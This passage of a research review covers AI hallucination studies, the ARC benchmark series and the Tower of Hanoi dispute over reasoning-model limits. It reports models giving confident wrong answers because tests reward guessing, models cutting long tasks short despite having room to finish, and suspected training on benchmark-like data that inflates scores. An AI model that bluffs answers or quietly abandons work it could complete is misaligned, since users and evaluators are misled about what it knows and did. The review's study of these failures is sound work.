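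That is good evidence that the scoring hinders a remedy, but weaker evidence that the scoring causes the guessing, because the researchers changed the tests and not the training. They also told four leading models the penalty for a wrong answer, and the models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose. Yet at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. Perhaps models would learn to guess less if developers trained them with such penalties, but the researchers didn't test this.

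### Two meanings of "inevitable"

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue that no training could eliminate hallucination. They treat an LLM as a computable function, a procedure that always finishes and returns an output. They treat the truth as another computable function, f, which gives the one correct output for each input. An LLM hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, there is some input on which its output differs from f's.

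Their proof uses Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. They list every training stage of every LLM under consideration as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define f so that f(s₀) differs from what h₀ returns for s₀, f(s₁) differs from what h₁ returns for s₁, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong on at least one input. If f(sᵢ) instead differs from what each of h₀ through hᵢ returns for sᵢ, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

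So for every LLM there is some possible truth it fails to reproduce. But the proof constructs that truth to defeat the model, and it doesn't show that the questions people ask have answers like that. It also gives no error rate. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) objects that infinitely many inputs can still make up a negligible share of the ones people use. Xu and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't apply to a model that can consult outside knowledge.

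Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample. A program that answers from a fixed list of questions and answers, uses a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Xu and colleagues also concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. The two results are compatible, because Xu's theorem rules out a model that answers every possible question correctly, and Kalai's program leaves nearly every question unanswered. Neither result shows whether a model could answer as much as current ones do and decline only when it would otherwise be wrong.

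Strict caution would also limit discovery. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defines a fact as any statement that the training source could contain. By this definition, a model that learned from Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one, and a model that avoided all such statements could never report a new theorem.

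### A signal for familiar names

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of what determines whether a model answers a question or declines. It studies Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using an approximate copy of the network made of "features", components that often correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of features promotes replies such as "I apologize, but I cannot find a definitive record". Any question in chat format activates this group, so the model declines by default. Features for familiar names and topics suppress this group.

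The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognise. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Outside the chat format, it completed a sentence about Batkin with "Pickleball", which fits the view that pretraining produces the guess and later training suppresses it.

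The restraint can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. The model declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers, but for Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper, which is good evidence that the features caused the error.

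Other work also suggests that this signal is only loosely tied to what the model knows. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that a similar mechanism in a small Google model operates even when the stored fact is wrong, as when the model, working in Arabic, places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. A later study in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread found that when a model role-played as a child, an "I don't know" signal grew stronger for a question the model could normally answer.

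Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the account is incomplete. They had to push features well beyond their normal activity to get these effects, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### How often models of 2026 invent facts

Measured rates of invented facts depend heavily on how a test treats a model that declines to answer. SimpleQA grades answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, but people often quote only the percentage correct. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder test of factual recall from October 2026, adds points for right answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and leaves the score unchanged when a model declines. Its separate "hallucination rate" is wrong answers divided by all responses that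 weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals.

We can estimate from the published scores what each model did with a hundred questions. The SimpleQA figures come from tests run for *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* in February 2026. Rows may not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding, and the two tests are not comparable with each other.

| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial |
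|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | SimpleQA | 71 | 28 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | SimpleQA | 49 | 44 | 7 |
| Grok 4 | SimpleQA | 49 | 47 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SimpleQA | 37 | 30 | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | AA-Omniscience | 59 | 5 | 37 |

Claude Fable 5.1 got more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon, but when it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one roughly 70% of the time, compared with 11% for Carbon. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a rate of 4%. But a model can have a low rate without knowing much. The tiny MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, in an earlier version of the ranking by Artificial Analysis, presumably because it declined to answer almost every question.

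Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 overall on a scale from −100 to 100. It lost most of its points on questions it declined to answer, and it stated something false on only about one question in twenty. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) overlooked this when it took the score as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable.

Longer answers are harder to get right. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test from February 2026 with 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-up questions. The test checks whether the sources a model cites exist and support its claims, so a model that declines to answer presumably makes few errors that count against it. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. On the research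 questions, search reduced citations of nonexistent sources from 38.6% to 7%, but the model still attached unsupported content to its sources 29.5% of the time. Stronger models have come out since, and the best current ones probably have lower rates.

### An obstacle or a cost

Storchan (2026), in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*, argues that hallucination limits what models can become. Longer and more complex tasks involve more claims than people can check, so a model that can't verify its own answers and reasoning can't be fully reliable. Storchan regards verifiability as a condition for reaching the next level of capability. Even if each claim is 99% likely to be true, a document with 100 claims has only a 37% chance of containing no false ones, assuming the errors are independent.

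On the other side, Kalai and colleagues call hallucination a product of training objectives and incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". Most of them worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in that conclusion, but their argument doesn't depend on trusting the company. Not knowing a birthday is no more a lack of intelligence than needing a calculator, and a model can look a fact up or admit that it doesn't know. OpenAI adds that admitting ignorance can be easier for a small model, because one that knows no Māori can say so, while one that knows a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. But this example also suggests that judging one's own limits gets harder as knowledge grows, which counts against the optimists.

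For short factual questions, the second view looks right. The theorem applies to models before further training, and Carbon's results suggest that a model can know a great deal and still decline most questions it doesn't know the answer to. It is less clear which view is right for long documents. They often don't contain a single question the model could decline, and a model can misreport a source it has just found, an error unrelated to how often a fact appeared in training. If models can't learn to catch those errors themselves, someone has to check each claim, which for some jobs would take as long as doing the work.

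## The ARC puzzles: a test of novelty revised each time models caught up

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet released in 2019 while at Google, is a collection of puzzles with small coloured grids. Every puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples, so looking things up doesn't help. Language models scored close to zero for years. Models have since nearly solved three versions of the test, but people still disagree about whether Chollet's explanation for the early failures was right.

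### Skill and intelligence

Chollet designed the puzzles to fit a definition of intelligence. He argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is good evidence of intelligence in a person but poor evidence in a machine. Someone who plays chess well must have learned it, using abilities that could have served for many other things. A chess program can owe its strength to rules that its programmers wrote, or to more practice games than anyone could play in a lifetime. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can give a program as much skill as they like at one task, and it may still be unable to learn anything else.

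Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. His formula averages over many tasks and many ways of learning them, but at its centre is a ratio:

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the task-relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is roughly how much the situations it must handle differ from those it has met. A system gets little credit for a skill if its makers built it in, or if the system needs a million examples to learn it. Nobody can calculate the ratio exactly, and Chollet considers it impractical to measure all of a system's prior knowledge. He recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge.

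*On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that this kind of efficiency is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one sign of it.

The original collection had 400 training puzzles and 600 for evaluation, 200 of which Chollet kept private. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids, 3.3 on average, and then a new input grid. The solver has to draw the matching output exactly, including its size. Grids have at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell is one of ten colours. Solving the puzzles takes only knowledge that Chollet considers close to innate, such as what an object is, how to count and what symmetry looks like.

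A small puzzle of this kind might have two examples, each on a black seven-by-seven grid. The first input has a red two-by-two block in the top left corner and one blue cell elsewhere. The output is a two-by-two grid, all red. The rule could be to copy the red shape, whatever is in the top left corner, or the most common colour other than black. The second input has a horizontal bar of three green cells near the bottom and four separate grey cells, one of them in the top left corner. Its output is a green grid three cells wide and one high, which rules out all three guesses. "Cut out the largest connected shape" fits both examples. If the test input has a vertical bar of five blue cells, a yellow two-by-two block and six scattered red cells, the answer is a blue grid one cell wide and five high. The next puzzle has a different rule, so a solver can't reuse this one.

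Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. They may not have been typical, since more than 1,700 crowd workers in a separate study averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles.

### Chollet's diagnosis and the o3 result

Until late 2024, language models did worse at these puzzles than much cruder programs. The program that won a 2020 competition solved about 20% by trying huge numbers of combinations of handwritten operations. GPT-3 scored zero, GPT-4 close to zero and GPT-4o 5%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize is the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run competitions on the puzzles.

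In that post, Chollet describes an LLM as a store of millions of small programs absorbed from human writing. A prompt fetches the program that fits it best, and the model applies it. With the right training data, this method can reach any level of skill at a familiar task. But a new puzzle requires the solver to combine old programs into a new one, and Chollet thought LLMs had no way to do that. If his diagnosis was right, a larger model with more data would still fail at new puzzles, even easy ones, until developers added a way for it to recombine knowledge while working on a problem.

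Then ARC Prize tested an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on 100 private puzzles. It solved 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle, at about $27 a puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, at about $4,560 a puzzle. A person would solve one for about $5. OpenAI had trained this o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training for comparison. Even with 1,024 attempts, the model failed on about 9% of the public evaluation puzzles, although people find those puzzles straightforward.

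The result could mean that Chollet was wrong about LLMs, since a reasoning model is still an LLM. He wrote that o3 proved "architecture is everything", but o3's loss was almost the same as GPT-4o's, which suggests that the change was mostly in the training after pretraining.

Chollet thought o3 was a new kind of system, one that searched through many possible chains of thought, probably with another model judging them, and then followed the best one like a program. He acknowledged that he was guessing, since OpenAI hadn't said how o3 worked. If he was right, models without such reasoning would go on doing badly however large they grew. That prediction could have failed, so his explanation does more than protect the diagnosis by deciding that any language model that passes is no longer just a language model. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports that the latest models without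 such reasoning were still doing badly as of March 2026.

The result probably didn't come mainly from brute search, although some attribute it to that because the model made 1,024 attempts. Six attempts were enough for 75.7%, and about 170 times as much computation added only 12 points. Later models needed far less computation. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that by July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored over 90% on the first two versions of the test at negligible cost per puzzle.

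The sceptics have better evidence that a system can solve many of the original puzzles without being generally intelligent. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights, trained only on ARC data in a little over four hours on one chip. It can't hold a conversation, but it solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles, close to o3's score on the private ones. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports a similar approach with an even smaller budget. These results show that we can't tell from the score alone whether a system's ability is general or narrow, though they don't show how o3 solved the puzzles.

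Practice is another possible explanation. Chollet argued in 2019 that a good test should not let developers raise scores by generating as much new training data as they like. By 2026 the Foundation believed that this had happened to ARC, whether or not developers intended it. A model can invent ARC-like puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on its successful reasoning, millions of times over. The Foundation's evidence is suggestive. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the standard ARC colour code, calling 3 green and 6 magenta, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. *PotARCin* (2026) returns to the original puzzles for this reason, and tests whether a model that draws the right output has a rule it can reuse in closely related problems.

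### Longer puzzles, then games without instructions

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same kind of grids. The Foundation wanted to isolate depth of reasoning, so a puzzle might require the solver to apply several rules in sequence or infer what a symbol meant. People needed several minutes to solve a typical puzzle, compared with about 30 seconds in the first version.

More than 400 untrained people tried the new puzzles, and the Foundation kept those that at least two people had solved in two attempts or fewer. Its leaderboard therefore lists the human score as 100%, but nobody is known to have scored that. In the set used to rank models, only about half of the people who tried a typical puzzle solved it. In December 2024, Chollet had expected a smart person to score above 95%.

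ARC Prize reported in December 2025 that the best entry in that year's competition scored 24% at $0.20 a puzzle. Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% by July 2026. On 4 December 2026 the Foundation announced that four competition teams had scored above 85% on the private puzzles. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a winning score of 91.25%, from open-source software that runs without an internet connection.

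ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 simple video games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has a few possible actions, but isn't told what the actions do or how to win. In one game, one action rotates a container and another pours paint, and the aim is to reproduce a picture shown in the corner of the screen. Players have to gather evidence by trying actions, rather than getting it all at once as in the first two versions. This is meant to test exploration and the choice of a goal as well as reasoning and planning.

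Scoring depends on how many actions a player needs. The score for a completed level is

(h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the number taken by the median person among those who finished the level. A cap limits the credit for beating people. Later levels count for more, and thinking between actions is free. A model that finished every level with twice as many actions as the median person would score 25%. One that finished only the first of five levels in every game, with three times as many actions, would score about 0.7%.

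The leading models all scored below 1% at launch, but that figure understated what they could do. The forum writer momom2 accuses the Foundation of choosing a measure that guaranteed high scores for people and low ones for AI. The Foundation squares the ratio to penalise trial and error, which is a reasonable aim, but the comparison favours people. More than 450 members of the public were tested in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, and the Foundation accepted it if two of them finished. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the results for the 25 public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. People who failed a level have no effect on its baseline. The private games, which the Foundation uses to rank models, are harder for people as well.

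Even so, scores rose quickly:

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
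| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other setup uses the provider's software to preserve the model's reasoning between moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for the set's 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, and the 62.7% run cost about $26,000. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. People are still much cheaper. The Foundation paid its testers about $130 a session, in which they tried nine games on average, plus $5 for each game they finished.

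Astra needed little experience of each game, but the scores count only actions and leave out what it learned in training, which matters under Chollet's definition. The Foundation tries to make prior knowledge useless by avoiding language, familiar symbols and any resemblance to existing games. Its own suspicions about the first two versions suggest how hard that is. A person who finishes a game in eight minutes, having never played anything like it, may have done something that a heavily trained model has not.

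### Whether the goalposts moved

Complaints about moving goalposts are much older than ARC. The writer Pamela McCorduck described how, whenever a computer did something new, such as playing good checkers, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. Chollet argued in 2019 that the critics had a point, because the intelligence in a checkers program was that of the people who wrote it, so skill at any single task couldn't settle whether a computer was thinking.

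That answer is harder to give for ARC, since Chollet built it to test the ability to learn. Each time models caught up, the Foundation had a harder version and still denied that AGI had arrived. But it can fairly say that it didn't invent these conditions after models succeeded. The post announcing o3's score stated that passing the test wouldn't amount to AGI and that ARC-AGI-2 had been in preparation since 2022. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says the series measures whatever gap remains between AI and people, so by definition its target changes as AI improves.

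Chollet also named a condition for stopping. He wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This commitment is the best defence against the charge, and it lets others check how the series is going. To find tasks that models couldn't do, the Foundation had to make them harder for people too. The first version took people about half a minute a puzzle. For the third, successful players needed a median of eight minutes a game, and most attempts at the public games failed.

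ARC-AGI-4, which the Foundation hopes to launch in early 2027, is supposed to test the invention of new ideas, which few ordinary people would find easy. If most people find the new tasks hard, Chollet's stopping condition may already be nearly met for puzzles and simple games, and the series will have started to measure something different from what earlier versions measured.

The Foundation's public statements have been less careful than its definitions. When it published the human results in April 2026, it wrote: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet said around the same time that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI. The improvement came within five months. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that ARC Prize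 then pointed out that ARC-AGI-3 is a limited test in closed environments and that saturating it doesn't prove AGI. These statements are consistent if passing is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. They do mean that each low score was evidence only about the models of the day, and treating it as a limit on language models in general was a mistake all three times.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that a narrow class of puzzles may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence. The Foundation replies in effect that its tests have tracked useful abilities, since o3's jump came shortly before coding agents became commercially successful. But that is a single coincidence in timing, and many other test scores were rising too. In 2019, Chollet himself set a stricter standard, that the makers of a test should measure how well its scores predict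 success on a range of real tasks.

### What solving the puzzles explained

Chollet's diagnosis of the first version held up fairly well. He predicted that bigger models of the same kind would keep failing and that some way of recombining knowledge during the task would help, and both predictions came true. But o3 differed from GPT-4o in several ways at once: reinforcement learning, long chains of thought, many attempts per puzzle and practice on ARC itself. Nobody outside OpenAI could remove these one at a time to see which mattered, the way Bai and colleagues did with their small networks trained to multiply.

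On the third version, much of what had looked like a weakness in GPT-5.6 Sol came from the way the test was run. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official setup discarded the model's reasoning after every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of cutting it off, the same model's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%. Chollet accepted such general settings as fair, so long as they were available to all customers and testers reported the cost.

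Before that, the Foundation had looked for the cause in the models' reasoning. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the Foundation's study of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In the paint game, Opus worked out within six moves that one action turned the container and another poured, but it never combined the two. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for the arcade game Breakout. The study describes the errors carefully but doesn't establish their cause. Four months later, Astra was writing down the rules of unfamiliar games in its own shorthand and using them to plan.

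Lost reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because scores in the standard setup also rose, from below 1% in May to 81.2% in December. ARC Prize credited Opus 5's share of the rise to stronger logical reasoning, but neither it nor Anthropic has explained what made the reasoning stronger. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5 was the company's first model developed after the format became public, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

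That matters for the Foundation's latest diagnosis, that models reason well only where they know a field well and can check their answers. The Foundation argues that people don't depend on knowledge in this way. The private games were supposed to be a field that no model knew. Only the developers know whether they trained their models on thousands of similar games. If they did, the diagnosis could still be right despite the 2026 scores, but otherwise it is probably wrong.

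## The Tower of Hanoi dispute: is the failure in the model or in the test?

Language models have surely met the Tower of Hanoi in training, since it is a standard exercise in programming courses. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), reported that reasoning models solved small towers and failed completely on larger ones. It suggested that they might face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Critics replied the same month that the test was responsible for the failures.

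The puzzle gets long very quickly. To move n disks, a player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then moves the largest disk, then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

M(n) = 2 · M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Three disks take 7 moves, 10 take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767. The method is the same throughout.

Shojaee and colleagues also used three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. Each puzzle gets harder as pieces are added, and a simulator can check every move. The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without long reasoning, compared DeepSeek's R1, which reasons at length, with V3, which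 does not, and also tested o3-mini. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer.

On easy puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better, and used fewer tokens. On harder ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond some size, the accuracy of both kinds dropped to about zero. For reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight disks. More surprisingly, as puzzles approached the size where a model failed, its reasoning got shorter, although the model had plenty of tokens left. It was also surprising that the models failed at about the same size when the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt.

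### Faults in the test, and what they left standing

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Lawsen says Claude Opus mostly wrote, made three main objections.

The first objection was that a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens could not have listed the moves for 13 disks, however well it reasoned. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so 12 disks need roughly 41,000 tokens and 13 need 82,000. The second was that the study had counted River Crossing cases with six or more pairs and a boat for three as failures, although these cases have no solution. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

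Shojaee and colleagues dropped the towers above 12 disks and the River Crossing cases with six or more pairs. Removing these embarrassing data points did not change the main result, because the models had already failed on smaller puzzles. Solving eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, and the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of the 255 required. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the token limit, but argues that models choose to stop early. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

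*Lost in Context* (2026) provides later evidence for this. It tested six models on up to 12 disks and classified their failures as either lack of capability or "context anxiety", which roughly means cutting a task short despite having room to finish it. It attributed 73% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 66% of DeepSeek-R1's to context anxiety, but only 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Apple had also tested the first two models. These numbers are hard to reconcile with Apple's finding that the lists went wrong early, rather than just ending early. Perhaps when a task requires a very long answer, a model skips the careful working and writes a list with early mistakes, but that is a guess.

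Answer length can't be the whole explanation. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting where the last answer had ended. Every answer was short, but the model still had trouble at around eight disks.

The same researchers found that the River Crossing result mostly disappeared. Gemini 2.5 Pro got as many as 100 pairs across with a boat for four, where the solution takes 197 trips and alternates between two pairs crossing and one pair coming back. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Apple's remaining argument was that its models had already failed with three pairs and a boat for two, which takes 11 trips. But Gemini solved the cases with a boat for two easily, so that failure was specific to particular models.

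Lawsen's program is weaker evidence than it looks, since models may have memorized such a famous one. Shojaee and colleagues refuse to allow tools because they want to test whether the model understands, just as a teacher bans software from an integration exam. That is reasonable for studying what a model can do unaided, but it doesn't support claims of fundamental barriers, since the model could write code instead, as it could for multiplication.

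The finding about the supplied algorithm also needs qualifying. For the Tower of Hanoi, the prompt contained a procedure that leads directly to the solution. The researchers added Checker Jumping to show that the finding was general, but that prompt contained a backtracking search, which tries each possible move and goes back if it leads nowhere. Carrying out that search by hand can take far more work than the solution itself, so it is unsurprising that supplying it didn't help.

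### How small errors add up

A much simpler explanation of the collapse involves no change in how the model reasons. Suppose that it gets each move right with probability p, and that a mistake on one move makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely. The probability of getting n moves right in a row is pⁿ. The length that the model completes half the time is

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

This is about 69 moves at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Each further nine multiplies the length by about ten. For the Tower of Hanoi, the chances of a perfect solution are, in whole percentages:

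| Disks | Moves | p = 99% | p = 99.9% | p = 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 100% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 0% | 0% | 4% |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will usually solve the puzzle with five disks and usually fail with eight, even though its accuracy per move is the same. Its success rate drops steeply because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

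The same formula, which assumes that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them, has been used to argue that language models are doomed. Either assumption can fail. Dziri and colleagues made a version of the argument about multiplication, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made another in a 2023 debate.

If a model gets each move right 99% of the time and corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective accuracy is 99.9% per move, and on average it gets ten times as far before an uncorrected mistake. Whether it can correct a mistake depends on the task. Apple's simulator allowed detours, so a model could recover from a legal but unhelpful move, but one illegal move in the final list made the whole answer wrong. A reasoning model can still catch an illegal move before it writes that list.

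The simple formula treats errors as independent. If errors cluster, more attempts finish without one than the formula predicts, and if the error rate climbs during the task, fewer do. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the formula fits real accuracy curves badly. One of their eight tasks was the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, labelled at random so that a memorised solution would be useless. They gave the models a rule for finding which disk to move, so the models had nothing to work out. The rule is to write the move number in binary and find the position of the last 1, counting from the right. Move 12 is 1100, where the last 1 is in the third position, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still fell with length, just as in Apple's study.

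They think that small errors in the attention mechanism accumulate until the model produces a wrong token. A formula based on this idea, with two adjustable numbers, fitted most of their data well. The account is plausible, but the fit supports it less than it might seem to, because the formula fitted about equally well whether or not they assumed the small errors were correlated.

Shojaee and colleagues had tried to rule out one version of the accumulating-errors explanation. Models normally pick each token partly at random, so a long answer gives them many chances to pick a bad one. The team reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always chose the most probable token, and it did slightly worse, which shows that random picking didn't cause the failure. The rerun doesn't rule out errors where the most probable token is itself wrong, which are the errors Raju and Netrapalli have in mind.

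### Following a plan without having to make it

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated deciding what to do from doing it. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99, then named words one by one and asked for the running total of their numbers. If "apple" is 17 and "grape" is −40, the total after both is −23. The model only has to look up each number and add it to the total, which requires no planning or outside knowledge.

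Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best of the smaller open models, Qwen3-32B, saw its chance of having made no errors fall below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models completed more turns without an error, although the small models already had the knowledge the task required.

Accuracy on individual steps also fell as the task went on, partly because the text grew longer, whereas the pⁿ formula assumes that accuracy stays constant. To look for another cause, the researchers replaced a chosen share of the totals in the conversation so far with wrong ones. With an error-free history, very large models were still nearly perfect at turn 100, but the more errors the history contained, the more mistakes models made at that turn. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it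 comes from pretraining, because the most likely continuation of a record full of errors is another error. Making models larger didn't eliminate it. The Qwen3 reasoning models didn't have the problem, perhaps because reinforcement learning had trained them to aim for the right answer, or because they worked out each turn afresh without using their earlier answers.

This is better evidence about a cause than any accuracy curve, because the researchers changed one thing and saw errors result. But they studied models that answer without reasoning, so the finding may not apply to the reasoning models Apple tested.

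Sinha and colleagues then gave reasoning models many words at once and looked for the longest list each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, those lengths would correspond to accuracies per step of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8%, so the three models would look almost identical on a test of single steps.

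### A million moves without a mistake

If accumulating slips cause the failure, correcting them as they happen should remove it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this on a 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without long reasoning, and it got every move right.

Their method has three parts:

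1. Every move is a separate request. The model sees the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns one move and the new position, which the software passes on to the next request. It never sees the rest of the history.
2. The software asks for the same move several times, until one answer is three votes ahead of any other.
3. It throws away any response that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, without trying to rescue an answer from it. In trials, such responses were a sign that the model had become confused.

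If each vote is right with probability p, and there is only one rival wrong answer, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The model's error rate was roughly one in a thousand. With p at 99.9% and k at 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, so the chance of a perfect million-move run is about 99.9%. Without voting, that chance would be 0.999 to the power of a million, which is effectively zero.

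The formula holds only if errors are mostly independent between votes. Discarding confused responses helped by reducing the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Even so, one move took 18 rounds. The error rate per move also hardly changed as the number of disks grew. If larger towers were beyond the model's reasoning, one would expect it to rise.

The models in Apple's study also had the algorithm and still failed, so the right strategy was not enough. The difference came from starting fresh at every move and voting on each one. Sinha and colleagues had found that voting on finished answers helped very little, probably because the errors had already spread by then. A sceptic can fairly reply that people chose the strategy and divided the task into steps, and that the memory was handled in software. The run shows that a language model can be a reliable part of a long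 process, but not whether it could have organised the process itself.

The method can also fail when a model usually gets a particular move wrong, a case the Tower of Hanoi happens not to test. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026), both affiliated with Apple, used one request per move on Checker Jumping. o4-mini handled most moves well, but on larger boards it got a few particular moves wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way. Voting makes the wrong answer even more likely on those moves. If a model is right 40% of the time, the formula gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning by three votes.

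They got past these moves by asking the model to predict the next eight moves instead of one, and combining predictions that began at neighbouring positions. A bad move often leads to an obvious contradiction a little later, which gives the model a chance to revise it. This change let o4-mini solve boards with 13 checkers a side, up from 11. The hard moves differed from one model to another, so the difficulty seems to come more from the models than from the puzzle.

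### What the shape of a curve can show

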